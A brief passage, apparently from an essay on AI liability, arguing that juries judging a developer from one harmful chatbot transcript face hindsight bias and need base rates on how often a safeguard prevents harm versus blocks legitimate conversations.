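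Hindsight can still lead a jury to judge developers unfairly. The jury sees one terrible transcript without the millions of harmless conversations around it, and a safeguard that would have stopped that conversation can seem obvious afterwards. The same safeguard might also block a teenager who is trying to describe sexual abuse and ask for help. To decide fairly whether the company should have used it, a jury would need to know how often it prevents harm and how often it blocks legitimate conversations, which makes the tests and base rates relevant again.
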